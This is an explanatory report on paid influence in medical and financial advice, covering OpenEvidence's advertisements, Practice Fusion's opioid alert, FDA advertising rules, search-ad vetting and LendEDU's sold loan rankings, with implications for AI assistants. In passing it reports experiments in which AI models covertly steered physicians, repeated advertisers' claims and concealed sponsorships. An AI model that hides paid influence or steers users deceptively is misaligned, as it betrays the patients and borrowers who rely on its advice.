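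In the same study, doctors paid by drug manufacturers moved towards slightly less effective drugs, but the change was too small to matter much to patients. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had taken money from the manufacturer switched patients to generic versions as quickly as other doctors did.

A wider review, *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), found similar results across 36 studies. Of the 101 separate analyses in those studies, 89 found that payments were associated with more prescribing of the payer's drugs, higher costs or more use of brand-name drugs. No study had only null results, though journals may be less likely to publish such studies.

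The figures on meals cannot be used to predict the effect of an advertisement on OpenEvidence, because a meal involves a conversation with a sales representative and perhaps a feeling of obligation, which a banner in an app does not. They do show that medical training gives limited protection against promotion. This is consistent with the experiment in which most of 225 physicians failed to notice that an AI model was steering them.

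### OpenEvidence and its advertisements

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions in ordinary prose, with links to medical research. A doctor might ask which drug to add for a patient with diabetes, heart failure and poor kidney function, and get a summary in a few seconds. Daniel Nadler founded the company in 2022, and investors recently valued it at $15 billion, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026).

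The best figures on OpenEvidence's use come from a study that the medical journal *JAMA* published in October. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About a third of the questions were about treatment and only 13.9% about diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty, and that three of the study's authors work for the company.

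Both findings matter for advertising because drug companies most want to influence answers about treatment, and a doctor working outside their own field is less likely to know that an advertised drug has a cheaper alternative.

Drug and device companies buy the advertisements. Doctors see them during the roughly five seconds they wait for an answer, according to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. OpenEvidence told the Times that 5% of questions carried advertisements. Doctors asked about 30 million questions in May, so about 1.5 million would have carried them that month. The share may vary a lot by topic, because a question about a new diabetes drug is worth far more to an advertiser than one about setting a broken wrist.

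Those advertisements appear to be very valuable. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians' medical search* put advertising revenue at about $150 million a year, citing The Information, when investors were considering a $12 billion valuation. Doctors were then asking a little over 15 million questions a month. If 5% of those questions carried advertisements, each of them brought in roughly $16. This estimate is rough because the 5% figure comes from several months later, but it suggests why a company would be reluctant to give up this income.

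OpenEvidence (2024) promises "an impenetrable separation" between its answers and its advertisements. It describes the systems that produce them as "fully unconnected", marks advertisements clearly and says advertisers have no influence on the answers. If these commitments hold, the model that writes the answers never receives the advertisements as input.

The doctor reads the advertisement just before the answer. If the answer describes dapagliflozin and empagliflozin as equally suitable, a doctor who has spent five seconds looking at an advertisement for one of them may choose that one, even though the advertisement did not change the text of the answer. Testing only the answers would miss this effect. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the advertisements that doctors see and compare what they prescribe.

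The policy also allows "contextual advertising", which usually means advertisements chosen to match what the reader is looking at. EMARKETER describes OpenEvidence's advertisements as appearing beside relevant content. If OpenEvidence matches advertisements to questions, some information must pass from the question to the advertising system, and "fully unconnected" can only mean that nothing passes back. The policy also permits areas of sponsored content and native advertisements, which resemble the material around them. It makes advertisers responsible for the accuracy of their own material, names no outside auditor, and allows the company to change the rules at any time.

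Its list of banned products includes alcohol, tobacco and gambling. The list does not include prescription drugs or mention opioids by name, although a general ban on "dangerous" products might cover some of them.

### What critics say

Nina Singh and Michelle Mello, in a *JAMA* Viewpoint summarised by Populer, accept that advertising lets clinicians use medical AI tools when their employers don't pay for a subscription. They are concerned about advertisements that appear beside relevant questions, especially when doctors see a lot of them. They call for clear separation and labelling, oversight by health systems and professional bodies, and strict limits on using a doctor's question to choose an advertisement. The last proposal would cost OpenEvidence the most, because the question makes the advertising space so valuable. It would still allow advertisements chosen by specialty, as in a printed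 cardiology journal.

Some of the other critics sell competing products. Wolters Kluwer owns UpToDate, a subscription service for clinicians. Its *Defining AI's role in the care setting remains a key challenge* reports a survey in which 77% of doctors and 61% of patients worried that sponsorship could bias AI answers. EBSCO also sells a rival product, and its *Are physicians easy prey?* describes advertising in clinical tools as part of a long history of drug promotion that includes sponsored lunches and branded pens. These companies' commercial interest doesn't make the concern wrong, but a survey about worries is weak evidence of whether any answer has been biased.

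OpenEvidence's best defense is that doctors choose to use it and find it helpful. The Miami Herald story cites studies, including one from the Mayo Clinic, that found its answers generally accurate and based on evidence. As with the Mount Sinai experiment, though, checking the answers for accuracy would not detect a preference for one good drug over another.

### How OpenEvidence compares with Practice Fusion

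The table compares the opioid alert with OpenEvidence's advertising as the company describes it.

| Feature | Practice Fusion's opioid alert | OpenEvidence's advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Price to doctors | Generally free | Free |
| Who paid | Purdue's marketing department | Drug and device companies |
| What the money bought | A say in the clinical advice itself | Space beside or before the advice |
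| When doctors saw it | With a patient's record open | While waiting for an answer |
| Label | The court papers describe no sponsorship label | Marked as advertising |
| Who shaped the clinical content | Practice Fusion staff and Purdue's marketers | OpenEvidence's system, without advertisers |
| How the seller justified the price | A forecast of extra prescriptions | No public information |
| Outside approval | None until the 2020 agreement | None in the published policy |
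| Evidence on prescribing | More extended-release opioids, from an uncontrolled comparison | No published measurement |

The most important difference between the two companies is what the money bought. In an internal email in April 2014, two years before the contract, someone at Practice Fusion warned a sales representative that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", unlike "a marketing program where a banner can be displayed and influence prescribing behavior". OpenEvidence has kept to the second kind of arrangement, and on the available evidence it has done nothing like what Practice Fusion admitted. But the email's author assumed that banners influence prescribing too. Banners are legally safer because doctors can see that they are advertisements.

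In other ways, OpenEvidence is becoming more like Practice Fusion. It began as a separate app, but in March the University of Texas Medical Branch built OpenEvidence into its electronic records (UTMB, 2026). In December, OpenEvidence offered every US health system and practice free integration with any certified records system (Pennic, 2026). Once integrated, the software can use details from the patient's record, such as several years of blood pressure readings. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, more than 60% of questions drew on such details six months after launch.

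This should make the answers better. It would also let an advertiser send a message to a doctor who is deciding how to treat a particular kind of patient, as Practice Fusion once offered Purdue. A company selling a blood pressure drug would pay a great deal to reach doctors whose patients' readings had risen for three years. Pennic's account of the launch does not mention advertising, so it is unclear whether doctors will see ads inside the records, or whether patient details could help select them.

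OpenEvidence will also be under pressure to earn more. Its $12 billion valuation was about 80 times its reported advertising revenue, and STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. 'We're not crazy monsters'* reports doubts about whether advertising can sustain its growth. Practice Fusion was under similar pressure in 2015, when an executive planning how to sell the opioid alert wrote of the "urgency" of finding revenue.

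Hospitals may be in the best position to set limits, because they sign a contract before connecting the software to their records, while an individual doctor who downloads a free app has to accept its terms. A hospital could insist on a version without advertisements, forbid the company from using patient details to choose advertisements, or require independent approval of anything a sponsor pays for, as prosecutors required of Practice Fusion.

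## Drug advertising law and paid search results about health

Drug companies in the United States may advertise to patients as well as to doctors if they mention the risks. On March 26, 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to 14 companies about search advertisements that named a drug and its use but not its risks. Most of the advertisements soon disappeared, and two economists studied where people looking up an illness went instead.

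### Search advertisements without risks

A sponsored link on Google had room for 95 characters, including the headline, according to MM+M's *DDMAC raps sponsored links for omission of risk info*. One advertisement for the cancer drug Xeloda used most of that space to invite people to "Learn About An Oral Chemotherapy Treatment For Colon Cancer" (Chiou and Tucker, 2020, *How Do Restrictions on Advertising Affect Consumer Search?*). The FDA's letters covered 48 drugs, 19 of which carried a boxed warning, the agency's strongest kind.

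Each advertisement linked to a website that listed the risks. The FDA told Roche, which made Xeloda, that the link was "insufficient to mitigate the misleading omission of risk information". By the same reasoning, a paid AI answer could not describe a drug's benefits and give its risks only on a cited web page.

According to ClickZ's *FDA Warning Could Put Pharma Giants Off Search Marketing*, a Google spokesperson said the letters were "directed at pharmaceutical search advertisers". But a search company can also influence how an advertisement looks. When the FDA later criticised a search advertisement for Gilead's antiviral drug Viread, RAPS asked in *FDA Chides Gilead for Google Advertisement* whether Google was to blame, and cited a marketing specialist who thought drug companies might not always be at fault in such cases.

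### What a drug advertisement must include

US rules depend on what an advertisement mentions. The table uses the categories in FDA's *Prescription Drug Advertising*, with invented examples.

| Type | Example | Risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Product claim: names the drug and its use | "Dapagliflozin helps people with heart failure stay out of hospital" | The main risks, balanced against the benefits, and access to fuller details |
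| Reminder: names the drug but not its use | "Ask your doctor about dapagliflozin" | None, but drugs with certain serious risks cannot use this format |
| Disease awareness, which the FDA calls "help-seeking": describes a condition but no drug | "Breathless on the stairs? Ask your doctor about heart failure" | None |

Advertisements that make product claims must present a drug's benefits and risks with fair balance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement can fail this test by covering the drug's effectiveness in greater scope, depth or detail than its risks. Presentation counts as well as content, so adding a line of small print to a page of benefits is not enough. The advertisement also may not leave out important facts, and FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a claim about effectiveness must include any significant limits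 on the drug's use.

Printed advertisements that make product claims must also include a "brief summary", often several pages long, of the drug's side effects, its effectiveness, and who should not take it. Television and radio advertisements can instead give a spoken "major statement" of the main risks, as long as they make "adequate provision" for people to find the rest, usually through a website or phone number.

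These categories fit conversations badly. After the 2009 letters, Eli Lilly ran a search advertisement for Cialis that offered only an official site and a voucher for a free trial. It did not say what the drug treats, but someone who had just searched for erectile dysfunction could infer it. Similarly, the name "dapagliflozin" below a question about heart failure drugs would look like a reminder advertisement, even though the question would make the drug's use clear.

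An AI company could also turn a reminder advertisement into a product claim by accident. If OpenAI accepted advertisements for drug brands and the model that introduces ChatGPT's advertisements described a drug as "a treatment for heart failure", the advertisement would need risk information that the drug maker had not planned to include.

In 2014, the FDA published draft guidance on advertisements with limited space. It advised companies to put the most serious risks beside the benefit, link to the rest, and choose another format if the benefit and those risks would not both fit. AI answers don't have this space limit. A model could even explain the risks that matter most to one patient, such as someone with poor kidney function, but it would then be giving personal advice on behalf of an advertiser.

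### The changes announced in September 2025

On September 9, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, to make drug advertisements give more information about risks. HHS announced that the FDA was sending thousands of warnings to drug companies and about 100 cease-and-desist letters over particular advertisements. In an accompanying fact sheet, HHS promised to extend oversight to "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions". It did not say whether this meant only drug companies' chatbots or general assistants too.

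HHS also planned to abolish the adequate provision option, which it called a "loophole" created in 1997. The option dates from 1969, but the FDA's 1997 guidance made it practical by telling companies how to comply (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*, 2026). Levy, Koblitz and Wasserstein (2025), lawyers in a field that depends on drug companies for clients, correctly point out in *HPM Fact Sheet* that television advertisements must already state the main risks in fair balance with the benefits.

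Without the option, a television advertisement would have to include the full brief summary. Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reported that the administration insisted the change "does not constitute a ban". Latham & Watkins thought it could work as a ban, since several pages of safety information won't fit into a minute. The FDA expected "a decrease or cessation of product advertising", according to Zywicki (2026), *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, an opinion article that opposes the plan.

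The option was still in force in early December 2026. In July, the FDA had scheduled a formal proposal for December. It was one of 43 proposed rules on the agency's agenda, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026). On November 11, Zywicki described the rule as "still in the early stages". Once the FDA published the proposal, the public would typically have 60 to 90 days to comment. The agency would then have to write a final rule and probably defend it in court.

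Enforcement has changed much faster. The FDA sent 296 letters about promotional material between September 9, 2025, and September 30, 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*. Of the 212 formal warning letters, 201 concerned drug brands' websites. These counts come from the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies, which has an interest in showing that the problems are online. Levy and colleagues suspected that the FDA had used AI to find violations and to write some of the early letters, which they thought might contain errors.

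The planned rule covers broadcasting, but drug makers already spend most of their advertising money elsewhere. By the same trade group's count, they spent $18.7 billion on digital advertising in 2025 and $6.9 billion on television. If television advertising became impractical, they would have more money to spend online, and AI assistants would be an attractive place to advertise.

### Where people went when the advertisements disappeared

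Chiou and Tucker used data from comScore, which tracked the browsing of more than 2 million people in the United States. They examined which sites people clicked on after searching Google, Yahoo or Microsoft's search engine for any of 61 terms for conditions and symptoms related to the 48 drugs, such as "breast cancer" and "hypertension". The data covered four months in 2009, two before the change and two after.

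The letters reduced search advertising by the targeted companies. The share of their websites that bought search advertisements fell from about 50% in March to 10% in April, while the share among other websites barely changed, from 12% to 14%.

The economists sorted the websites into types and estimated how each type's share of clicks changed, after allowing for lasting differences between websites and search terms. They measured these changes relative to how often people gave up on the results and searched again.

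| Type of website | Change in share of clicks per site (percentage points) | Clear at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies that received letters | −0.71 | No |
| Foreign pharmacies, herbal remedies and marijuana advice ("non-regulated") | +0.53 | Yes |
| Forums and other content written by users | +0.41 | Yes |
| Non-profit, university and government sites | +0.37 | No |
| Other commercial sites, such as WebMD | +0.28 | No |

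These numbers look tiny because each search led to many sites. If every term drew clicks on all three search engines, there were about 70 sites per search, and the average site received 1.4% of the clicks. A gain of half a percentage point would then be substantial for a single site.

Chiou and Tucker conclude that restricting drug advertising does not necessarily lead people to more balanced sources, and they emphasise the gains of herbal sellers, foreign pharmacies and forums. That conclusion is fair, but their results don't support the stronger claim in their introduction that people turned to these sites "rather than" to official ones. Non-profit and government sites gained nearly as much per site, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the groups. All four groups had similar and statistically significant gains in unpaid clicks.

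The figures are also averages per site. Non-profit and government sites made up 23% of the sample and non-regulated sites 1.1%, so the first group may well have gained more visits in total.

The researchers used searches for medical devices as a comparison, because a general shift in how people looked up health information should have affected those searches too, but the FDA's letters should not have. They found no clear change in visits to herbal sites, forums or official sites after device searches. But they had only 1,284 observations for devices, compared with 52,064 for conditions. Their estimate for non-regulated sites was a gain of 0.9 points, larger than in the main results, but the comparison rules out very little because the margin of error was wide enough to include both a big rise and a fall.

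Other checks are more convincing. Click patterns changed little in the same months of 2008. Companies that removed all their advertisements lost a clear share of clicks, while those that kept some did not. People who searched for a drug by name often reached its website through an unpaid link, so the missing advertisements mattered most to people who had a condition in mind but no particular drug.

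The study followed people only as far as their first click, so it can't show whether anyone bought a fake drug or stopped taking a real one. Forum users may also have found good advice there. Google eventually developed a format that satisfied the FDA, and the drug companies' advertisements returned.

### What this means for removing advertisements from AI answers

The FDA's action in 2009 removed one group of advertisers but left their less regulated competitors. OpenAI's current rules could have a similar effect. The maker of a "heart health" supplement might be able to advertise below a general question about heart failure when the maker of dapagliflozin could not. In the United States, a company can sell a supplement without first proving to the FDA that it works. OpenAI's ban on unsupported treatment claims should exclude the worst cases, but advertisers can still imply a benefit without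 claiming it.

Removing all ads from a conversation, as OpenAI's rules already require in sensitive cases, avoids this problem. So the Chiou and Tucker results are a stronger argument against banning only drug-brand ads than against keeping all ads out of health answers.

People would also have less reason to go elsewhere, because an assistant without advertisements still answers the question, while a search engine that loses an advertisement leaves users to choose among links of very uneven quality. The answer's quality depends on what the model learned and which pages it retrieves. If it retrieves forums and supplement sellers, the same shift could happen inside the answer, where the user would be less likely to notice it.

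### The European ban and the law in New Zealand

Both the United States and New Zealand restrict drug advertising to the public, although Public Citizen, a US consumer group that asked the FDA in July 2026 to ban it, states that they are the only developed countries that allow it "unfettered". New Zealand, for example, requires an advertisement to describe a medicine's uses, precautions and side effects, and an industry service checks most advertisements before publication.

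European Union Directive 2001/83/EC requires member states to ban advertising of prescription medicines to the public. Companies may still advertise many non-prescription medicines, run vaccination campaigns that the authorities have approved, and provide information about diseases that does not refer, even indirectly, to a medicine. A European campaign about breathlessness could therefore be legal only if it did not hint at dapagliflozin.

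A ban like this would be difficult in the United States because the Constitution protects commercial speech. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. Later decisions require the government to show that a limit on truthful advertising directly serves an important purpose and is no broader than necessary. HHS argues that its planned rule would only require advertisers to include more facts, which courts accept more readily than a ban. Zywicki argues that the cost of including those facts would stop companies from advertising anyway.

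The EU's medicines directive defines advertising by its purpose, covering any information or inducement "designed to promote" the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of medicines. The *Damgaard* case (2009) concerned a Danish journalist who had praised a rosehip product online. The EU's Court of Justice held that a third party's statements can count as advertising even if that person acts independently of the manufacturer. In *MSD Sharp & Dohme v Merckle* (2011), the court allowed a company to publish a prescription medicine's packaging and official leaflet on a website for people who looked for them, provided the company did not select or rewrite that information for promotional reasons.

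Both decisions matter for AI because a model rewrites almost everything it retrieves. The table shows how the general rules would probably apply to three situations. These are inferences, since none of the rules mentions AI answers.

| Situation | United States | New Zealand | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug maker pays for a recommendation in the answer | Advertising, legal only with fair balance; kickback law may forbid it | Advertising, legal only with the required information | Banned |
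| A drug maker's own chatbot praises its drug | The drug maker's advertising or labelling, subject to FDA rules | The drug maker's advertising | Banned |
| A general assistant repeats a drug maker's claims without payment | Probably outside the FDA's advertising rules | Unclear, depends on whether the answer promotes a sale | Probably information, but possibly advertising if its purpose is to promote |

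The laws also differ on who is responsible. The US statute covers prescription drug advertisements that a manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes others to issue. If a drug maker bought a recommendation and the model left out the risks, the FDA would pursue the drug maker first. New Zealand's Medicines Act also covers whoever publishes an advertisement, which could include the AI company. In the European Union, under *Damgaard*, independence from the drug maker would not by itself exempt an AI company from the advertising rules.

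US drug makers must also send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it, and the agency criticised Gilead for failing to submit its search advertisement. A company that paid for placement in AI answers would have no fixed text to submit or check in advance, because the model writes a new answer each time. This may deter cautious drug makers even if AI companies offer such placement.

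Unpaid answers are harder to regulate. The models in the Mount Sinai experiment often repeated an advertisement's claims, and they might do the same with a drug maker's web page. The patient would read the same one-sided account, but the FDA's advertising rules would probably not apply because nobody paid for the answer. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could act against an AI company that deceived its users, and a patient might also sue. US law usually protects websites from liability for what other people write on them, but that protection is hard to apply when the company's own model writes the text.

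### Whether drug advertising helps or harms patients

The main argument for advertising drugs to patients is that many people have untreated conditions, and the main argument against it is that it sells patients expensive drugs they may not need. Good evidence supports both claims.

*Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions* (Eisenberg, Singh and Sood, 2022) describes an experiment with 2,874 Americans aged 40 to 64 who were at risk of cardiovascular disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch five one-minute advertisements for heart drugs, the same advertisements with prices added, or five one-minute advertisements for other products, such as electronics. One of the drugs was Entresto, which treats heart failure.

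The people who saw drug advertisements became less resistant to switching medication. The share who were "very unlikely" to switch fell by 5 percentage points, and the share "very unlikely" to search online for the drug fell by 6. The share "very likely" to switch rose by only 0.4 points, so the paper's description of the effects as "large" is hard to accept.

The study found that drug advertisements had no clear effect on viewers' plans to exercise or eat healthily, though critics worry that such advertising discourages both. Viewers were more likely to agree strongly that exercise and healthy eating are important, by 5 and 8 points respectively. They were no more likely to plan to ask a doctor about the drugs, although the advertisements urge people to do so. Adding prices to the advertisements made no clear difference.

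The researchers tested many outcomes, and once they strictly corrected for this, they could no longer be confident that the differences were real. They also asked participants about their intentions right after showing them the advertisements, but did not track what participants later did.

Studies of sales and prescriptions measure behaviour more directly. In *Ask Your Doctor?* (2019), Sinkinson and Starc examined television advertising for statins, which lower cholesterol. Political campaigns buy up advertising time before elections and displace drug advertisements, more in some places than others. Sinkinson and Starc used the resulting differences in how many drug advertisements people saw, because these differences were unrelated to people's health. A 10% increase in a company's advertisements raised its revenue by 0.76%, while the same increase by its rivals lowered it by 0.55%. Most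 of the effect came from new patients.

Some of those patients may not have needed a statin. A 2013 study by Niederdeppe and colleagues used surveys and television schedules to estimate how many statin advertisements people had seen. HHS cites the study and claims that "brief exposure" to the commercials raised the odds of a high cholesterol diagnosis by 16% to 20% in low-risk patients, but the researchers did not show anyone a commercial. The association was concentrated among people at low risk of heart disease, which suggests some unnecessary treatment, though people who watch a lot of television may differ in ways that surveys miss.

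Some of the best evidence in favour of drug advertising comes from studies of antidepressants. In *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (2018), Shapiro compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of television market borders, where similar people see different numbers of advertisements. Advertising one antidepressant increased prescriptions for its competitors as well. Much of the advertising apparently persuaded people to seek treatment for depression rather than to choose a particular brand. Shapiro later found that antidepressant advertising also reduced absence from work.

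An experiment by Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2005, shows both the benefit and the harm. Actors posing as patients made 298 unannounced visits to 152 doctors, who had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. Some actors described major depression, and others described an adjustment disorder, which is distress that follows a stressful event and often improves without drugs. On each visit, the actor asked for the advertised antidepressant Paxil, asked about medicine in general, or made no request.

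| Share of visits in which the doctor prescribed an antidepressant | Asked for Paxil | Asked about medicine in general | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder | 55% | 39% | 10% |

Doctors undertreated depression when patients did not ask for medication, so an advertisement that prompted patients to ask could help them. But asking for Paxil also made doctors more than five times as likely to prescribe an antidepressant for an adjustment disorder, where the case for one is weak. Compared with asking for Paxil, a general request led to more treatment for depression and fewer prescriptions for adjustment disorder. This supports disease awareness campaigns over brand advertising, though the patients were actors following scripts, and real patients may ask less directly.

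The experiment also suggests that a patient who asks for dapagliflozin at an appointment because an AI assistant recommended it may well get it, whether or not anybody paid for the recommendation.

Drug companies do not necessarily advertise their best drugs. Patel, Hwang and colleagues (2023), another study that HHS cites, examined the drugs advertised most on US television from 2015 to 2021. Official bodies in Canada, France or Germany had rated 73 of them for added benefit over existing treatments, and 53 of the 73 (73%) had low ratings. A related study by DiStefano and colleagues found that the share of promotional budgets spent on consumer advertising was about 14 percentage points higher for drugs with low added benefit.

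Those ratings describe the average patient. A drug with little added benefit overall may still be the best one for somebody who can't tolerate the alternatives, and more advertising may reflect more competition between similar drugs. But a drug clearly better than its rivals needs less advertising, since doctors will prescribe it anyway. The highest bid in an auction for space beside health answers would therefore be a poor guide to the best treatment.

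### How Google vets health advertisers

Fair balance and similar rules govern the content of advertisements. Search companies also have to decide who may advertise, and Google tightened its checks on advertisers mainly after scandals.

Google forfeited $500 million in August 2011 to settle a federal investigation into advertisements from Canadian online pharmacies. Google admitted it had known since 2003 that importing prescription drugs from these pharmacies was generally illegal, and that its staff had still helped some of the pharmacies improve their advertisements. The $500 million represented Google's revenue from the advertisements and the pharmacies' revenue from US customers. After learning of the investigation in 2009, Google began requiring certification for pharmacies that wanted to advertise to Americans.

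Not all of these pharmacies were dangerous. Chiou and Tucker describe a study in which researchers tested drugs they had ordered online. None of the drugs from foreign pharmacies with outside certification had the wrong ingredients, while some from uncertified pharmacies were not authentic. But only 8 of the 170 pharmacy websites in Chiou and Tucker's own data had such certification.

Google's competitors had similar problems. In August 2009, the internet monitoring companies LegitScript and KnujOn reported that about 90% of the online pharmacy advertisements they examined on Microsoft's Bing came from businesses operating illegally. The sample was small, and LegitScript sells certification, so it benefits when search companies require advertisers to be certified.

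The next large failure was in addiction treatment. Treatment centres paid a great deal for patients with good insurance, and some marketers bought search advertisements for what looked like neutral helplines, then sold the callers to whichever centre paid most. Callers could not tell that the person on the phone earned a commission. After *The Verge* described this trade in September 2017, Google stopped selling advertisements on many addiction treatment searches.

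The halt also affected honest centres, which lost a way to reach people who urgently needed them. Google resumed the advertisements in the United States in July 2018 for centres certified by LegitScript, which checks things including their licences, the backgrounds of their senior staff and their written policies. These checks are much more demanding than an automated scan of an advertisement's wording, but they can't show that a programme suits the person who clicks.

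Certification does not always keep out advertisers that users would want to avoid. Since 2019, Google has required US advertisers on searches about getting an abortion to apply for certification and to carry a label stating whether they provide abortions. In 2022, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, searched for abortion clinics and pills in states with laws ready to ban the procedure. It found that about 28% of the advertisements at the top of the results came from centres that try to dissuade people from having abortions. Many of these centres were complying with the policy, because Google's rules allow them to advertise with the right label. The protection therefore depended on whether people noticed and understood the label.

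## Paid rankings on loan comparison websites

LendEDU, a US website that compares student loans and other financial products, told readers that payments from lenders did not affect its rankings. But in emails to those lenders, its managers quoted a price per click for first place. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against the site in February 2020, and LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. LendEDU had presented the positions it sold as its own judgment of which lenders were best, and an AI assistant that sold places in its answers about where to borrow would be doing something very similar.

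### How lenders bought their positions

Shop Tutors, Inc. has run LendEDU since 2014. The site offered rate tables, star ratings and numbered lists, including a "top 9" for refinancing student loans. The company described this content as "objective", "honest", "accurate" and "unbiased", according to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020).

*FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case*, a post on a debt advice website, reprints much of the evidence in the complaint. The table shows LendEDU's dealings with four lenders that refinanced student loans.

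| Lender | What happened | Position |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fell to third; LendEDU asked for $9.50 a click to restore it and accepted $8.50. LendEDU later asked for $16 and accepted $15 | Returned to first and stayed there |
| Second | Agreed to pay $16 a click | Rose from fourth to third |
| Third | Paid for third place, then increased its payment | Rose to second |
| Fourth | Refused to pay more for second place | Fell to fifth or lower |

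The second lender's contract promised a rank "[n]o lower than position 3". LendEDU's chief executive, Nathaniel Matherson, requested the $9.50 himself and copied in a colleague.

This evidence is unusually direct because the emails and a contract link the price to the position. They don't show that anyone got a worse loan. The lender that paid for first place may also have offered the best rates, and the FTC did not have to prove otherwise.

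Costs like these can still affect borrowers. If one click in 50 led to a loan, a lender paying $15 a click would spend $750 to find each borrower, and it would have to recover that money.

The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees or their friends, relatives and associates had written or made up 111 of the company's 126 reviews on the website Trustpilot. All 111 gave five stars. One reviewer, supposedly a high school student researching personal finance, was the administrator of the company's retirement plan. An AI model that searched the web for a trustworthy comparison site could have read and repeated those reviews.

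### What the order changed

The final order bans LendEDU and three of its managers from misrepresenting how objective their rankings are or how payment affects the rankings. They must also disclose any effect of payment on the rankings and any significant connections with the companies they rank. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $43,280 when the FTC announced the settlement. Like most settlements, it binds only the parties, and no court ruled on the allegations.

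The order does not stop LendEDU from selling positions. LendEDU tells readers that "many or all" of the companies it features pay it, and that "compensation and editorial research influence how products appear". This disclosure appears above articles such as Hanna's *How to File a Student Loan Complaint*, updated in December 2025. It is much more honest than calling the rankings unbiased, but readers still can't tell where the lender in first place would have ranked without its payment.

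### The legal test for deception

US law bans deceptive business practices but leaves the term undefined. The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to Congress, and the FTC (2016) repeated it in a policy on advertisements that resemble ordinary content. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead people.
- Those people are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
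- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled. LendEDU explicitly claimed that its rankings were objective, which was false, judging by the emails, and readers could reasonably believe the claim. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. The lenders' payments support that presumption, since few companies would pay $16 a click for a position that did not affect readers' choices.

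The FTC usually leaves opinions alone, but even if "best lender" is only an opinion, the agency can act if the website doesn't honestly hold that opinion or misrepresents its basis. LendEDU could have ranked lenders by almost any standard, as long as it didn't describe a position it had sold as a judgment of quality. An AI company would have the same problem if it sold a recommendation and let its model present it as impartial advice.

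Under the 1983 letter, the FTC also considers how a practice affects the group it targets, such as terminally ill people offered a supposed cure. It could therefore consider how a recommendation would look to someone who needs rent money by Friday. The FTC is slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. That reason applies less to student loan refinancing, which few people do often enough to learn from experience.

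A disclosure in fine print may not correct a misleading headline, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer later learns the truth. An assistant that recommended a lender in its first sentence and mentioned the lender's payment five paragraphs later would create a legal risk.

### Rankings that promise nothing

LendEDU was an easy case because it explicitly promised objectivity. Many rankings come with no such promise, and an AI assistant may simply name three lenders. The FTC's letters to search engines cover such cases.

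In 2002, FTC staff advised search engines to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones. They updated the advice in June 2013, after finding that compliance had declined, and sent it to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, according to Orrick's *FTC Updates Guidance for Search Engines on Advertising* (2013). Their main principle, quoted in Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”*, is that people ordinarily expect a search engine to choose and rank unpaid results by relevance, so including or ranking a result even partly because of payment "is a form of advertising". A search company can therefore mislead people by not disclosing the payment.

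The word "including" covers a loan comparison service that lists only the lenders that pay it, even if it ranks those lenders honestly by interest rate.

FTC staff wanted labels immediately in front of a paid result or in the upper left corner of a block of advertisements, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*. They also wrote that the principle applies "regardless of the precise form that search takes now or in the future", as quoted in TechRadar's *FTC to search engines*. An AI answer based on a web search seems to fit that description. If the answer recommends a lender within a paragraph, the nearest equivalent would be a word such as "sponsored" just before the lender's name. The company would have to make sure the label appeared every time, but the models in the flight-booking experiment often concealed a sponsorship.

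The letters are staff guidance, so ignoring them isn't in itself illegal. The ban on deception they are based on is binding, but no court has settled what people expect from an AI answer. People may expect more impartiality from one than from a page of search results, because the assistant appears to have weighed the options for them.

### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

Payment can also distort what a service tells people about their chances of getting a loan. Credit Karma gives its members free credit scores and shows them offers for cards and loans. In September 2022, the FTC accused it of telling members that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards or had "90% odds" of approval when many did not qualify.

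For many of the "pre-approved" offers, lenders refused almost a third of applicants, according to an FTC statement quoted by CBS News in *Credit Karma tricked customers into thinking they were pre-approved for credit cards*. CBS News's own claim that people "usually" did not qualify contradicts this figure, since about two-thirds of applicants were not refused. Still, people told they are pre-approved do not expect a one-in-three chance of rejection. Refused applicants waste time, and lenders' checks may slightly lower their credit scores.

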